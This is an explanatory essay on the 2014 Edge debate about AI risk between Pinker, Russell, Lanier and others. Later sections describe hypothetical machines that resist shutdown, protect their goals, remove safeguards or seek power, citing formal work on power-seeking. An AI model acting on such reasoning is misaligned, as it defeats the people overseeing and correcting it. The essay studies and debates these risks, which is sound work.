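# Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on "The Myth of AI" (Edge, November 2014)

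## Lanier's talk and the contributors who answered it

*The Myth Of AI* is a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that the online magazine Edge published on 14 November 2014. Lanier argued that the idea of machines becoming a superior form of life is a modern religion, and that belief in it does more damage than the machines do. Edge invited comments and lists 18 contributors, two of whom took opposing views of the danger from a very intelligent machine. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes popular books on language, the mind and the history of violence, thought that people who fear an AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered that the serious worry is a competent machine pursuing a badly specified objective.

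### Edge and the warnings of 2014

The literary agent John Brockman created Edge out of the Reality Club, a group of mostly New York intellectuals who met for seminars from the start of the 1980s until 1996. When the group moved to the web in 1997, Edge kept the old name as the heading for invited comments on a talk or essay.

According to Brockman's introduction to the talk, Lanier stopped by to see him in San Francisco, thinking about news reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could threaten humanity. Lanier talked for an hour without interruption. As he was leaving, the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff arrived, heard what the subject had been, and told Brockman to look out for his piece the following week. The piece, about bombs that can pick their own targets, ran on the front page on 12 November.

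Brockman did not think the subject was new. He cited the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species, and a later book by the astronomer Martin Rees. *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, had partly renewed interest in the subject. Brockman asked for comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's talk or the wider topic.

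Russell had already written about the subject earlier in 2014, in "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines", an article with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, complained in a January 2015 post, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, that most readers of the coverage would remember only that Hawking found AI scary, and would miss both the reasoning and the fact that a leading AI researcher shared it.

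### Goals, utility and intelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. His argument also requires a few other terms, and much of the dispute on Edge depends on them.

A *final goal* is one a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because doing so helps it reach a final goal. For example, someone who wants to visit her sister may want a train ticket only because it lets her make the trip.

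With machines, engineers can write the final goal as a *utility function*: a rule U that assigns each possible outcome a number. A machine can rarely be certain what an action will lead to. So it multiplies the number for each outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action a, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a route planner assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. The motorway offers an 80% chance of being on time and the back road 90%. The expected utilities are 8 and 9, so the planner picks the back road. It doesn't need to be conscious, or to want anything in the way a person does, to make this calculation. A cleverer planner would estimate the probabilities better and find roads the first one missed, but its utility function could stay the same.

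Bostrom generalises that last observation into the *orthogonality thesis*: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate the decimals of pi. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Bostrom pairs it with *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The pi calculator needs computers and electricity, as does a machine with almost any other task. A person can accept the orthogonality thesis without having thought about instrumental convergence.

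### What Lanier argued

Lanier criticised the term "AI", which he thought people use for two entirely different things. One is a set of techniques, such as recognising faces or proving theorems. He liked these and had worked on them as chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. The other is a story in which the techniques lead to a new creature that will surpass people and take over. Lanier thought the enthusiasts who welcome the takeover and the critics who dread it share that story, and he wanted to get rid of it. He even suggested that AI would probably be less of a threat if it were real than it is as a fake.

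Lanier had several harms in mind. The least controversial was the "AI winter", the slump in funding and careers that follows when researchers promise too much. A less familiar one concerned recommendation systems, which suggest films, books or people to date. Such a system learns from people's choices, but people choose from what it has already shown them. The data therefore reflect how well its earlier suggestions worked as much as what people would have liked without them. Separating measurement from manipulation would require a population the system had never influenced, and hardly any remain. Lanier thought people accept the suggestions anyway because they believe the system is intelligent. He expected "a mass incompetence" to result, and contrasted it with Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

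Lanier's best-developed example was machine translation. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to find a compact set of rules that would turn one language into another. In the 1990s, a group at IBM and others succeeded by collecting a very large body of human translations and matching new documents against it phrase by phrase. Language changes daily, with the news and with slang, so the services have to keep gathering fresh examples from millions of translators, who mostly do not know about it and are not paid for it. The translators' earnings, meanwhile, fall. Lanier rejected the usual comparison with makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed once cars arrived, because the translation service stops working properly without the translators. To present the service as a freestanding mind, a company has to leave out the translators' role.

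One standard answer is that translators, like everyone else, enjoy the free services such systems provide. Lanier replied that these are informal benefits and people cannot live on them alone. A musician who is paid only when she plays earns nothing on a night when her child is ill, and wages, savings and property exist because people get sick and old.

Lanier then compared belief in AI to religion. Believers, he said, expect a threshold, an end of days, after which a supreme entity runs the world. Organised religion, he said, has often asked people to serve a deity when they were really serving its priesthood, and he saw the same arrangement in translators who help "the AI" and so enrich whoever owns the largest computers. This is a serious point about who gets paid, but it does little to rebut the warnings of Musk and Hawking. Companies can underpay translators whether superintelligence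 is dangerous or never arrives, and a forecast that resembles an old religious one can still be true.

Lanier addressed the danger directly with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody finds a way to print small, cheap drones that can fly off and kill a person. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many that nobody can find and stop them all. In the other, an AI system takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier argued that it makes no difference which happens, because the harm comes from the *actuator*, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. A random process with enough drones would be just as bad. He concluded that society has to work out how to keep people from doing harm with such devices. He considered this an uncomfortable political problem and thought that technologists escape into fantasies about AI to avoid it.

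The advice about drones is sound whatever one thinks about AI, but Lanier's inference from it is weaker. He stipulates that both versions do the same thing, so they are equally bad by assumption. A very capable controller might change everything he holds fixed: how it gets hold of the printers, what it does when people try to stop it, and which other devices it turns to once the drones are gone. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar objection in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He compared Lanier's reasoning to crediting humanity's rule over the planet to its actuators instead of its intelligence.

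Lanier's second, more modest reason was that no algorithm of 2014 was good enough to run the drones. This was a point about timing, and he does not seem to have thought such machines impossible. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a blog post from the end of the same month, cites a *Vanity Fair* article in which he considered human-like machines likely by around 2100. The blogger added that none of the prominent sceptics that autumn claimed that human intelligence depends on something no machine could have. They objected to how people were describing the AI of the day.

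### The contributors

Besides Pinker and Russell, Edge lists the physicists Lee Smolin, Lawrence Krauss and Neil Gershenfeld, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the writers Kevin Kelly and Pamela McCorduck, the geneticist George Church, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, the former Microsoft chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold, the historian of technology George Dyson, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, the musician and investor D.A. Wallach, Michael Shermer of *Skeptic* magazine, the biologist Stuart Kauffman, the neuroscientist Robert Provine and the software designer Kai Krause. The list doesn't show who agreed with whom, but the positions of Kelly, Smolin and McCorduck are on record because Kelly later put his comment on his own site and Muehlhauser quoted passages from the other two.

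Smolin was puzzled that, as far as he could see, people who worry about a coming superintelligence had only one argument, "a prediction based on Moore's law" (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Some futurists did argue roughly like this. Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a vast expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s. But Bostrom did not argue this way, and Muehlhauser said MIRI did not either.

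Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, agreed with Smolin about the facts and drew more conclusions from them. He made four points in The Technium's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*.

1. AI is not improving exponentially. Kelly had asked researchers about this for an article. They could show him exponential growth in what goes into AI, such as processors and data, but none in the intelligence that comes out, partly because nobody has a scale for measuring intelligence. He concluded that people have decades to prepare.
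2. If an AI makes decisions that people dislike, they will reprogram it. Kelly called this an engineering problem, and wrote that as far as he could tell no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted.
3. An AI that reprograms itself to lock people out is the least likely of many scenarios. Engineers would have no reason to build a system that nobody can alter, and would find it extremely hard to build one that nobody can hack. Kelly also could not see what the machine would gain. It might just as well decide to let anyone change it.
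4. Fear is a poor motive, and the work ahead is an opportunity. Machines that drive cars or aim weapons need explicit rules, and human ethics are too inconsistent to supply them as they stand. In writing the rules people would have to clear up their own morality, much as children can improve their parents.

The second point holds only if the third does, because people can correct a machine only if it leaves them able to. The second point was also wrong on the evidence available at the time. In 2012, as MIRI's January post recounts, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost the company 440 million dollars. Kelly could fairly answer that the firm survived, and that he had expected machines to make big mistakes which people would then correct. The case still shows how much damage software can do before anyone steps in.

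Kelly gave some evidence against his own position on the third point. He observed that humans cannot easily rewrite their own basic mental code, which suggests that the ability to do so would be a disadvantage in evolution, and he allowed that AIs "may need the same self-protection". This at least hints at what a machine might gain from being hard to alter. Muehlhauser answered that a system has a reason to protect its goals whatever they are, which is a case of instrumental convergence.

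In the Technium piece, Kelly also replied briefly to Lanier's main complaint. He was not worried about the myth, because people use "AI" for whatever machines cannot do yet. Once a machine can do it, they call it machine learning or something else, so AI stays a myth even when everybody uses it all day.

McCorduck stood between the camps. She had written a history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, and had discussed the subject at the group's first meetings in 1980, according to Edge's recollection in Gizmodo's *Edge Asks the Intellects*. She accepted that machines were getting smarter and held that the benefits and the perils are equally real. Her examples were a machine that looks after frail old people and one that decides whom to kill on a battlefield. She wanted ethicists, jurists, computer scientists and philosophers to work out slowly what such machines should do, and to keep revising the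 answers. The main professional society for AI research had already been running panels on these questions for five years. She endorsed Bostrom's view that this is the essential task of the century, and Muehlhauser ended his post with her paragraph, the one he most agreed with. Yet neither of her examples involves a machine that escapes control, so someone who thought Bostrom's scenario far-fetched could agree with everything she wrote.

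### Brooks and the reply from MIRI

Brooks had published his view three days before Lanier's talk appeared, in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), an essay that answered the press coverage of the preceding months. He had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was running another robot company, Rethink Robotics. He advised readers to relax, and thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years.

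He argued that the worriers had seen real progress in one aspect of intelligence and mistaken it for progress in all of them. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples, had enabled machines to sort inputs into classes. A network can pick out the videos that contain cats without knowing what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it has no overarching goals.

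Brooks used one of his own products, the Roomba, to show how far AI had to go. He considered it perhaps the robot with the most volition of any in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its acoustic sensors no longer detect dirt. But it does not distinguish people from other obstacles, and it has no concept of houses or of people having anything to do with the dirt. Researchers had tried for decades to give machines that kind of common sense. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had written down millions of logical sentences about the world since the 1980s, but Brooks judged that it had still not led to a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

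Brooks thought faster computers would not close the gap by themselves. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and they managed it mainly through mathematics, with some help from computing power. He argued that to be successfully malevolent, an AI would need to understand the world directly, have hands or tools that could outdo people's, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He expected each of these to be much harder than the landing. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Progress since then has been far faster than he expected.

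MIRI's post of January 2015 discussed Brooks's essay and a review of *Superintelligence* by the philosopher John Searle. MIRI agreed with Brooks about the AI of 2014 and called him "entirely correct" that computing power alone does not produce intelligence, but Bostrom had not said otherwise. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers gave median estimates of a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070 that machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these estimates too confident and put more weight on later dates.

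He still wanted work on safety to start early, and the post gives two reasons. The first is that a reliable machine may take longer to work out than a merely capable one. If the capable one is 200 years away and the safe one 250, even 200 years is too short. The second is that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks himself cited a study of 95 predictions, in which experts had done no better than laymen, and concluded that everyone was guessing, yet he put human-level AI centuries off. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, remarked in a comment that this was odd. If the date is unknown, nobody can know that it is far away. In 1850 a well-informed person could have doubted that anyone would build an aeroplane within 60 years, but would have had no grounds for saying that it must take centuries.

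The more important disagreement was about malevolence. Brooks assumed that a dangerous AI must mean harm. Searle made this assumption explicit. He argued that a machine without consciousness cannot have real malice, so machines that rise up and kill people "all by themselves" are no real danger. MIRI answered with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Perhaps, as Searle held, Deep Blue did not literally play chess, since it was not aware of doing so, but Kasparov still lost. The important things for him were which positions the program steered towards and how good it was at reaching them. Bostrom imagines a machine with that sort of skill over physical objects in general. Such a machine could do harm without malice, just as an invasive species can drive animals to extinction without hating them.

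If that is right, Brooks's list of requirements gets shorter, because the machine would still need great competence in the physical world but no intention towards people. The post acknowledges that Bostrom's argument assumes that faulty code can have consequences in the world, that programmers can build a general counterpart to Deep Blue, and that a mismatch between the code they intended and the code they wrote would not simply stop the machine from working. Knight Capital is evidence for the first assumption. In 2014, the Roomba's inability to tell its owner from a chair was a fair reason to doubt that programmers were close to achieving the second.

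## Pinker's argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

Brooks doubted that anyone would soon build a machine capable of malevolence, and Searle doubted that a machine could have real malice at all. In his 2014 comment, Pinker asked why a very intelligent machine would want to overthrow people. He thought people who expect this are mistaken about where the wish for power comes from.

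1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means of reaching a goal.
2. Goals are separate from that ability. As Pinker put it, "being smart is not the same as wanting something".
3. History has produced the occasional power-mad despot or serial killer, but their drives come from natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate.
4. Such drives are therefore not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems, and a superhumanly intelligent robot need not have them.

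Pinker probably made another point before this passage. When MIRI quoted the passage that November, it changed the opening to "[one] problem". *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), a news item on Edge, gives the opening as "The other problem". In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), an essay he wrote for Edge two months after the comment, Pinker discussed timing and safeguards before nearly the same passage. The missing point may have been one of those, but this is a guess.

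### Evolved and designed minds

Pinker later explained why high intelligence and a craving for power might occur together, in remarks quoted in the blog post *Pinker on machine intelligence safety* (2016). Natural selection is competitive, so many of the highly intelligent organisms it produces also crave power and can be callous towards anyone in their way. People know high intelligence mainly from their own species, where it often comes with ambition and cruelty, so it is natural for them to suppose that one brings the other. Machine intelligence would come from human design, so Pinker did not expect it to bring a wish to dominate, except in machines that people program to subjugate others.

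If competition gave humans both intelligence and a craving for power, the fact that humans have both is poor evidence that any intelligent thing will crave power. Similarly, someone who had only seen birds fly might conclude that anything that flies must lay eggs. Aeroplanes don't, because their makers wanted only flight.

Evidence from humans also supports Pinker's argument, since many brilliant people have no interest in ruling anyone and many tyrants were not especially brilliant. In his 2015 essay, Pinker found it telling that many "techno-prophets" never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilisation. The remark is partly a joke at the expense of male futurists, but it can be developed into an argument. Men and women are about equally intelligent, yet men commit far more murders, so the inclination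 to violence can vary a good deal while intelligence stays about the same. The comparison is less helpful on power in general, since women also seek high office, often for what they can do with it.

Pinker separates goals from intelligence because of the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a physical process of calculation. In the 2015 essay he traced this view from Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning is reckoning, to Alan Turing's work on simple machines that can compute any computable function. Put crudely, Pinker wrote, beliefs are a kind of information, thinking is a kind of computation, and motivation is a kind of feedback and control. A thermostat has a very simple version of this feedback and control. It compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. As with the route planner, better forecasts would help it do its job without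 changing the setting.

The blogger who quoted Pinker's later remarks blamed his relaxed attitude on ignorance of cultural evolution, the process by which ideas and techniques spread or die out as people copy them. The objection has some merit. Companies copy successful designs and drop the others, so machines face a kind of selection too, and Pinker cannot assume that selection applies only to living things. But selection does not always favour a craving for power. Farmers have bred cattle for docility over thousands of years. The outcome for machines depends on which traits their buyers and builders reward, and Pinker's contrast between evolution and design does not settle that.

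Pinker showed only that a designed intelligence need not want to dominate. To conclude that it will not, he would also have to show that nobody will give it such a goal, on purpose or by mistake, and that it will have no other reason to seek power.

### Common ground with Bostrom

Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI replied that he was glad Pinker agreed with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker's conclusion is weaker than the thesis, because it requires only that a highly intelligent machine without a craving for power be possible, whereas Bostrom holds that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible. But Pinker's premise, that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", is about as broad as Bostrom's thesis.

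Pinker's premise is too broad to give much comfort. If intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, it does not bring kindness or any interest in whether people survive either. Anyone who accepts the premise has to give up both the fear of a robot despot and the hope, which some people hold, that a sufficiently clever machine would work out that it ought to treat them well. Predicting which goals machines are likely to have requires knowing what goals engineers will try to give them and how often they will succeed.

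Pinker and the people he criticised agreed more than the tone of his comment suggests. Muehlhauser agreed that it is anthropomorphic to expect superhuman machines to behave like megalomaniacs, and said that MIRI did not expect this. MIRI was worried about instrumental convergence, in particular that control over the world would be useful to a machine with almost any final goal. Pinker had argued against the idea that a machine would want power for its own sake, but a machine could want power as a means without any of the primate circuits he described.

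### The diagnosis of the fear

In his best-known phrase, Pinker wrote that visions of an AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This is a claim about why people fear AI, and it could be false even if everything he said about intelligence and goals is true. One could test it by checking whether men worry about AI more than women do, or whether people who care a lot about status worry more than others. Pinker gave no evidence of this kind in the passage.

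Pinker's diagnosis seems right about some fiction. Michael Shermer, who also commented on Lanier's talk, applied it to the mostly male writers of AI dystopias. In a passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes, he said they seemed to be projecting emotions such as vengeance and bellicosity, which he thought no programmer would bother to include in an AI. He cited Pinker's 2015 essay in support.

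Pinker's diagnosis fits MIRI badly. Muehlhauser's example was the pi calculator, which would get rid of people because they might interfere, for instance by building a rival AI. Perhaps nobody will ever build such a machine, but it would not care about rank or enjoy winning.

Even if Pinker were right that everyone who fears AI is projecting, AI could still be dangerous. A man may distrust a bridge only because he fell off a ladder as a child, but the bridge may still have a cracked beam, and somebody has to inspect it to find out. If most people who fear AI are projecting, though, the number of people who fear it is not much evidence of danger. But once someone offers an argument, we have to judge its premises on their merits.

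It is easy to explain the fear of AI in other ways. *Amplifiers/Implementers Of Consciously-Directed Human Choices*, a musician's answer to Edge's 2015 question, adopts Pinker's phrase but gives a different explanation: as people lose their old gods, they expect new ones, and so they imagine AI as either a saviour or Satan. Lanier had also attributed the fear to religion. A critic could likewise attribute other people's lack of worry to their careers in technology or their attachment to the idea of progress. All of these explanations might be true of some people, but none of them helps to estimate the risk.

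### The longer version of January 2015

For its 2015 annual question, Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people answered that January, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. Pinker answered with the essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, in which he repeated the alpha-male passage with small changes and added practical reasons for calm.

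Pinker wrote that a human-made information processor could in principle match and exceed the human mind, and he found the prospect exhilarating. But he doubted that anyone would have a sustained economic reason to build one. He pointed out that the inventors of the car did not have to duplicate the horse, and that a device that predicts epidemics does not need to attract a mate or avoid rotten meat. Companies have since found an economic reason, because they want systems that can do a very wide range of work. Such systems do not have to resemble a person in the ways Pinker listed.

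His next reason was that progress was "hype-defyingly slow". Human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, he wrote, as it always had been, and many of the recent advances had "shallow roots". This forecast has held up poorly. Even in 2015, it gave little support to his conclusion that the fears were a waste of emotional energy, because even a distant risk needs someone to plan for it. In his reply to the 2014 comments, Muehlhauser had put the greatest risks of both AI and climate change several decades off, and pointed out that thousands of researchers and policymakers were already working on the climate while only a handful worked on the safety of advanced AI.

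Pinker thought the danger of AI was closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. Older software stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 turned into 2000. Little went wrong, which is presumably why he chose the example. But programmers had spent years correcting the software, so the example can also support people who want to start addressing AI's dangers early.

Pinker's most direct response to the warnings is about safeguards. He called it "bizarre" to think that roboticists would not build in protection against harm as they worked. They would need only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars, not special rules of robotics or a new moral philosophy. He also addressed a worry that does not depend on AI wanting to dominate. An AI might be so good at reaching one of its programmed goals, such as obtaining energy, that it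 would disregard another, such as human safety. He answered that this assumes AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. He expected engineers to introduce it in small steps, learn from each one, and stay in control throughout.

This is a reasonable description of how many technologies became safer. But Americans had been driving mass-produced cars for about sixty years, and a great many people had died in crashes, before federal rules required seat belts in new cars in 1968. Learning from accidents works when the early accidents are small enough to survive and people can tell what caused them. Pinker's confidence therefore depends on his forecast of slow progress, which would give engineers time to learn.

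A table saw also differs from an intelligent machine in that it cannot work out how to remove its own blade guard. Pinker saw the difficulty, because he next asked whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards. He replied with "Why would it want to?" and then the alpha-male passage. This answers the worry that a machine would rebel out of pride, but not the worry that it might remove a safeguard because the safeguard is slowing down its assigned work. Pinker had just described a machine with such a motive in the example about energy.

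Finally, Pinker considered a human villain who builds an army of robots to cause mass destruction. He pointed out that such stories are cheap to imagine, and that many separate things would have to go right for the villain:

- He must combine a thirst for pointless mass murder with brilliance in technology.
- He must recruit and manage a team whose secrecy, loyalty and competence are perfect.
- The operation must survive detection, betrayal, police stings, blunders and bad luck.

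The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each calculated assuming the earlier parts have happened. If each of the three parts had a one in ten chance, an attempt would have a one in a thousand chance of success. These numbers are illustrative; Pinker gave none. The reasoning is sound, but the probability depends on what technology is available. The story includes a team because one person could not do all the work. If AI systems did most of it, the villain would need fewer accomplices, and fewer people could betray him.

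In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield applied a similar chain of conditions to the AI itself, which Shermer quoted in Scientific American. People would have to build an AI equal to a human, the AI would have to understand fully how it works and then improve itself into a superintelligence, the superintelligence would have to start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was improbable though not impossible. The combined probability of the five conditions depends heavily on how likely each one is. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the total is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Winfield also allowed that the machine might start consuming resources "accidentally or maliciously", and an accident would not require an evil genius.

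## Russell's reply that a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous enough

Russell worried about this kind of accident. "Of Myths and Moonshine", his comment on Lanier's talk, appeared on Edge later than most of the others. He named two fellow contributors, Brooks and Nathan Myhrvold, but not Pinker. The comment still works as an answer to Pinker, because the danger Russell described does not require a machine that wishes to dominate.

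### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell opened with a story about nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, warned that people who hoped to get power from transmuting atoms were talking "the merest moonshine". According to the historian Richard Rhodes, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated that neutrons could split uranium, and he went home with very little doubt that the world was headed for grief. Brooks had put dangerous AI centuries away, and Russell replied that somebody can see how to do a thing within hours of an expert calling it impossible.

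The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but not that powerful AI was near in 2014. Szilard had only an idea on 12 September. His uranium experiment came five and a half years later, and the first reactor didn't run until December 1942, so people had years of warning, though few knew it.

Pinker answered this kind of argument in his 2015 essay, without mentioning Russell. He granted that experts have comically dismissed advances that soon arrived, but said that this "cuts both ways", because experts have also promised nuclear-powered cars, underwater cities and colonies on Mars. Both men chose cases that suited them. To learn how far to trust experts who call something impossible, one would have to count all such statements, including the many correct ones that nobody remembers.

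Russell, though, wrote that nothing in the story shows AI will end the world, and that a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" is enough. Pinker's list does not refute that. Even if nine out of ten promised breakthroughs never come, the tenth is worth preparing for if it could be a disaster. But Russell's standard is very low. Many disasters meet it, and nobody can prepare for them all. To choose among them, people need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is and how much preparation would help. Russell offered no estimate, so his case depends on his account of how a machine would go wrong.

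### The two premises

Russell thought many of the contributors were answering bad arguments, such as crude uses of Moore's law or stories in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He wanted them to address Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued in 2008 that most highly capable systems would develop certain basic drives. Russell's own concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions. By this he meant decisions with high expected utility, where a human designer has presumably specified the utility function. He saw two problems:

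1. The utility function may fail to match what humanity values, and it is very hard to say exactly what that is.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help it succeed in its assigned task.

Russell's argument depends on the machine having both a bad utility function and a reason to stay in operation. If it had no reason to stay in operation, people could switch it off and try again. They would have little reason to want a machine off if it protected itself but had exactly the right values.

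Pinker could accept the first premise without changing his view of intelligence, since he also held that goals come from outside it. He had asked why a machine would want to take over, and under the second premise it would want to because control would help it do its job. Russell added that making better decisions, whatever the utility function, was the mainstream goal of AI research, and that the world was spending billions a year on it. Pinker's later argument that an evil genius with a robot army would probably fail doesn't apply, since Russell's scenario has no evil genius.

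Muehlhauser had already given Pinker much the same answer in his post for MIRI of 18 November 2014, which also replied to Smolin and Kelly. The post was updated when Russell's comment appeared, to welcome it as echoing some of the same points. Muehlhauser made a stronger claim than Russell, that control of the world would help with almost any goal. He thought self-improvement would help too, because a more capable machine is better at reaching any goal. He also claimed that a machine would protect its goals, though it might let somebody alter them if it strongly trusted that person to make the change better than it could. He did not expect a superhuman machine to trust people that much.

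### Variables that the objective leaves out

Russell also gave a mathematical reason why a small omission in a utility function could do great harm. If a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. People may hate the result if they care about one of those other variables. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

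Russell gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how this works. A factory draws w units of water from a river, where w can be anything from 0 to 100. Its output x can be at most 10 + 2w. The owner tells a machine to maximise output and does not mention water, so n is 2 and k is 1:

$$\max x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 10 + 2w,\quad 0 \le w \le 100$$

The machine sets w to 100 and gets an output of 210. But a nearby town can spare only 20 units. To account for this, the owner subtracts 5 from the score for every unit above 20:

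$$\max \; x - 5\max(0,\, w - 20)$$

Each unit of water still adds 2 to the score up to 20 units. After that, each unit adds 2 but also subtracts 5, so the machine stops at w = 20, with an output of 50. The original plan gets 210 − 400 = −190 on the corrected score. The machine made no mistake in carrying out that plan, and a better optimiser would also have drained the river.

The machine pushed water use to its limit only because more water allowed more output. The colour of the factory roof is also missing from the objective, but changing it would not affect output. An omitted variable is in danger only if it affects the objective through some constraint. This limits Russell's argument, though he allows for it by saying "often". Still, much of what people value takes up land, energy, money or time that a machine could use for something else.

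Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into a general model. A person wants more of each of L features of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the features, where J is less than L. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included feature, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

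That need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. They therefore also work out when the person's utility must fall without limit. Roughly, this requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unmentioned feature can fall far enough. In a typical case, each extra bit of a feature matters less the more of it there is.

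Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four values. None of the values can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system has made-up starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designer tells it to maximise only revenue and engagement. It may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which total 20, the best possible. It then carries on to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of about 14, which is lower than at the start. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

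Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature as it was. Any gain on its objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to tell a machine to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. The other is for people to keep revising the objective. At each stage they choose the features that matter most to them at that point, and they change the list before the robot has gone too far. This guarantees an improvement if the robot wastes nothing, does not change the world faster than people can react, and does not stop them from changing its objective. The engineers Pinker describes, who introduce AI in small steps and correct it as they go, use much the same method. The model supports Pinker as long as those conditions hold, but Russell's second premise is a reason to doubt that the robot would let people change its objective.

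### Whether capable machines would seek power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested that premise mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asking whether the fear of power-seeking machines is merely anthropomorphic, as Pinker and others had suggested. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward.

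They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front puts the answer on the scale of a single reward. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state, which it can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in forever, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

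The main proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay makes that other state the best. So every function that favours shutdown has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and usually many. If there are nine other such states and the rewards are random and independent, shutdown is best one time in ten. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal over the long run not to let a ghost kill the player immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

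This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, because nothing in the model resembles an ape. It is weaker as a forecast, because Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They support the part of Russell's premise about survival, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense.

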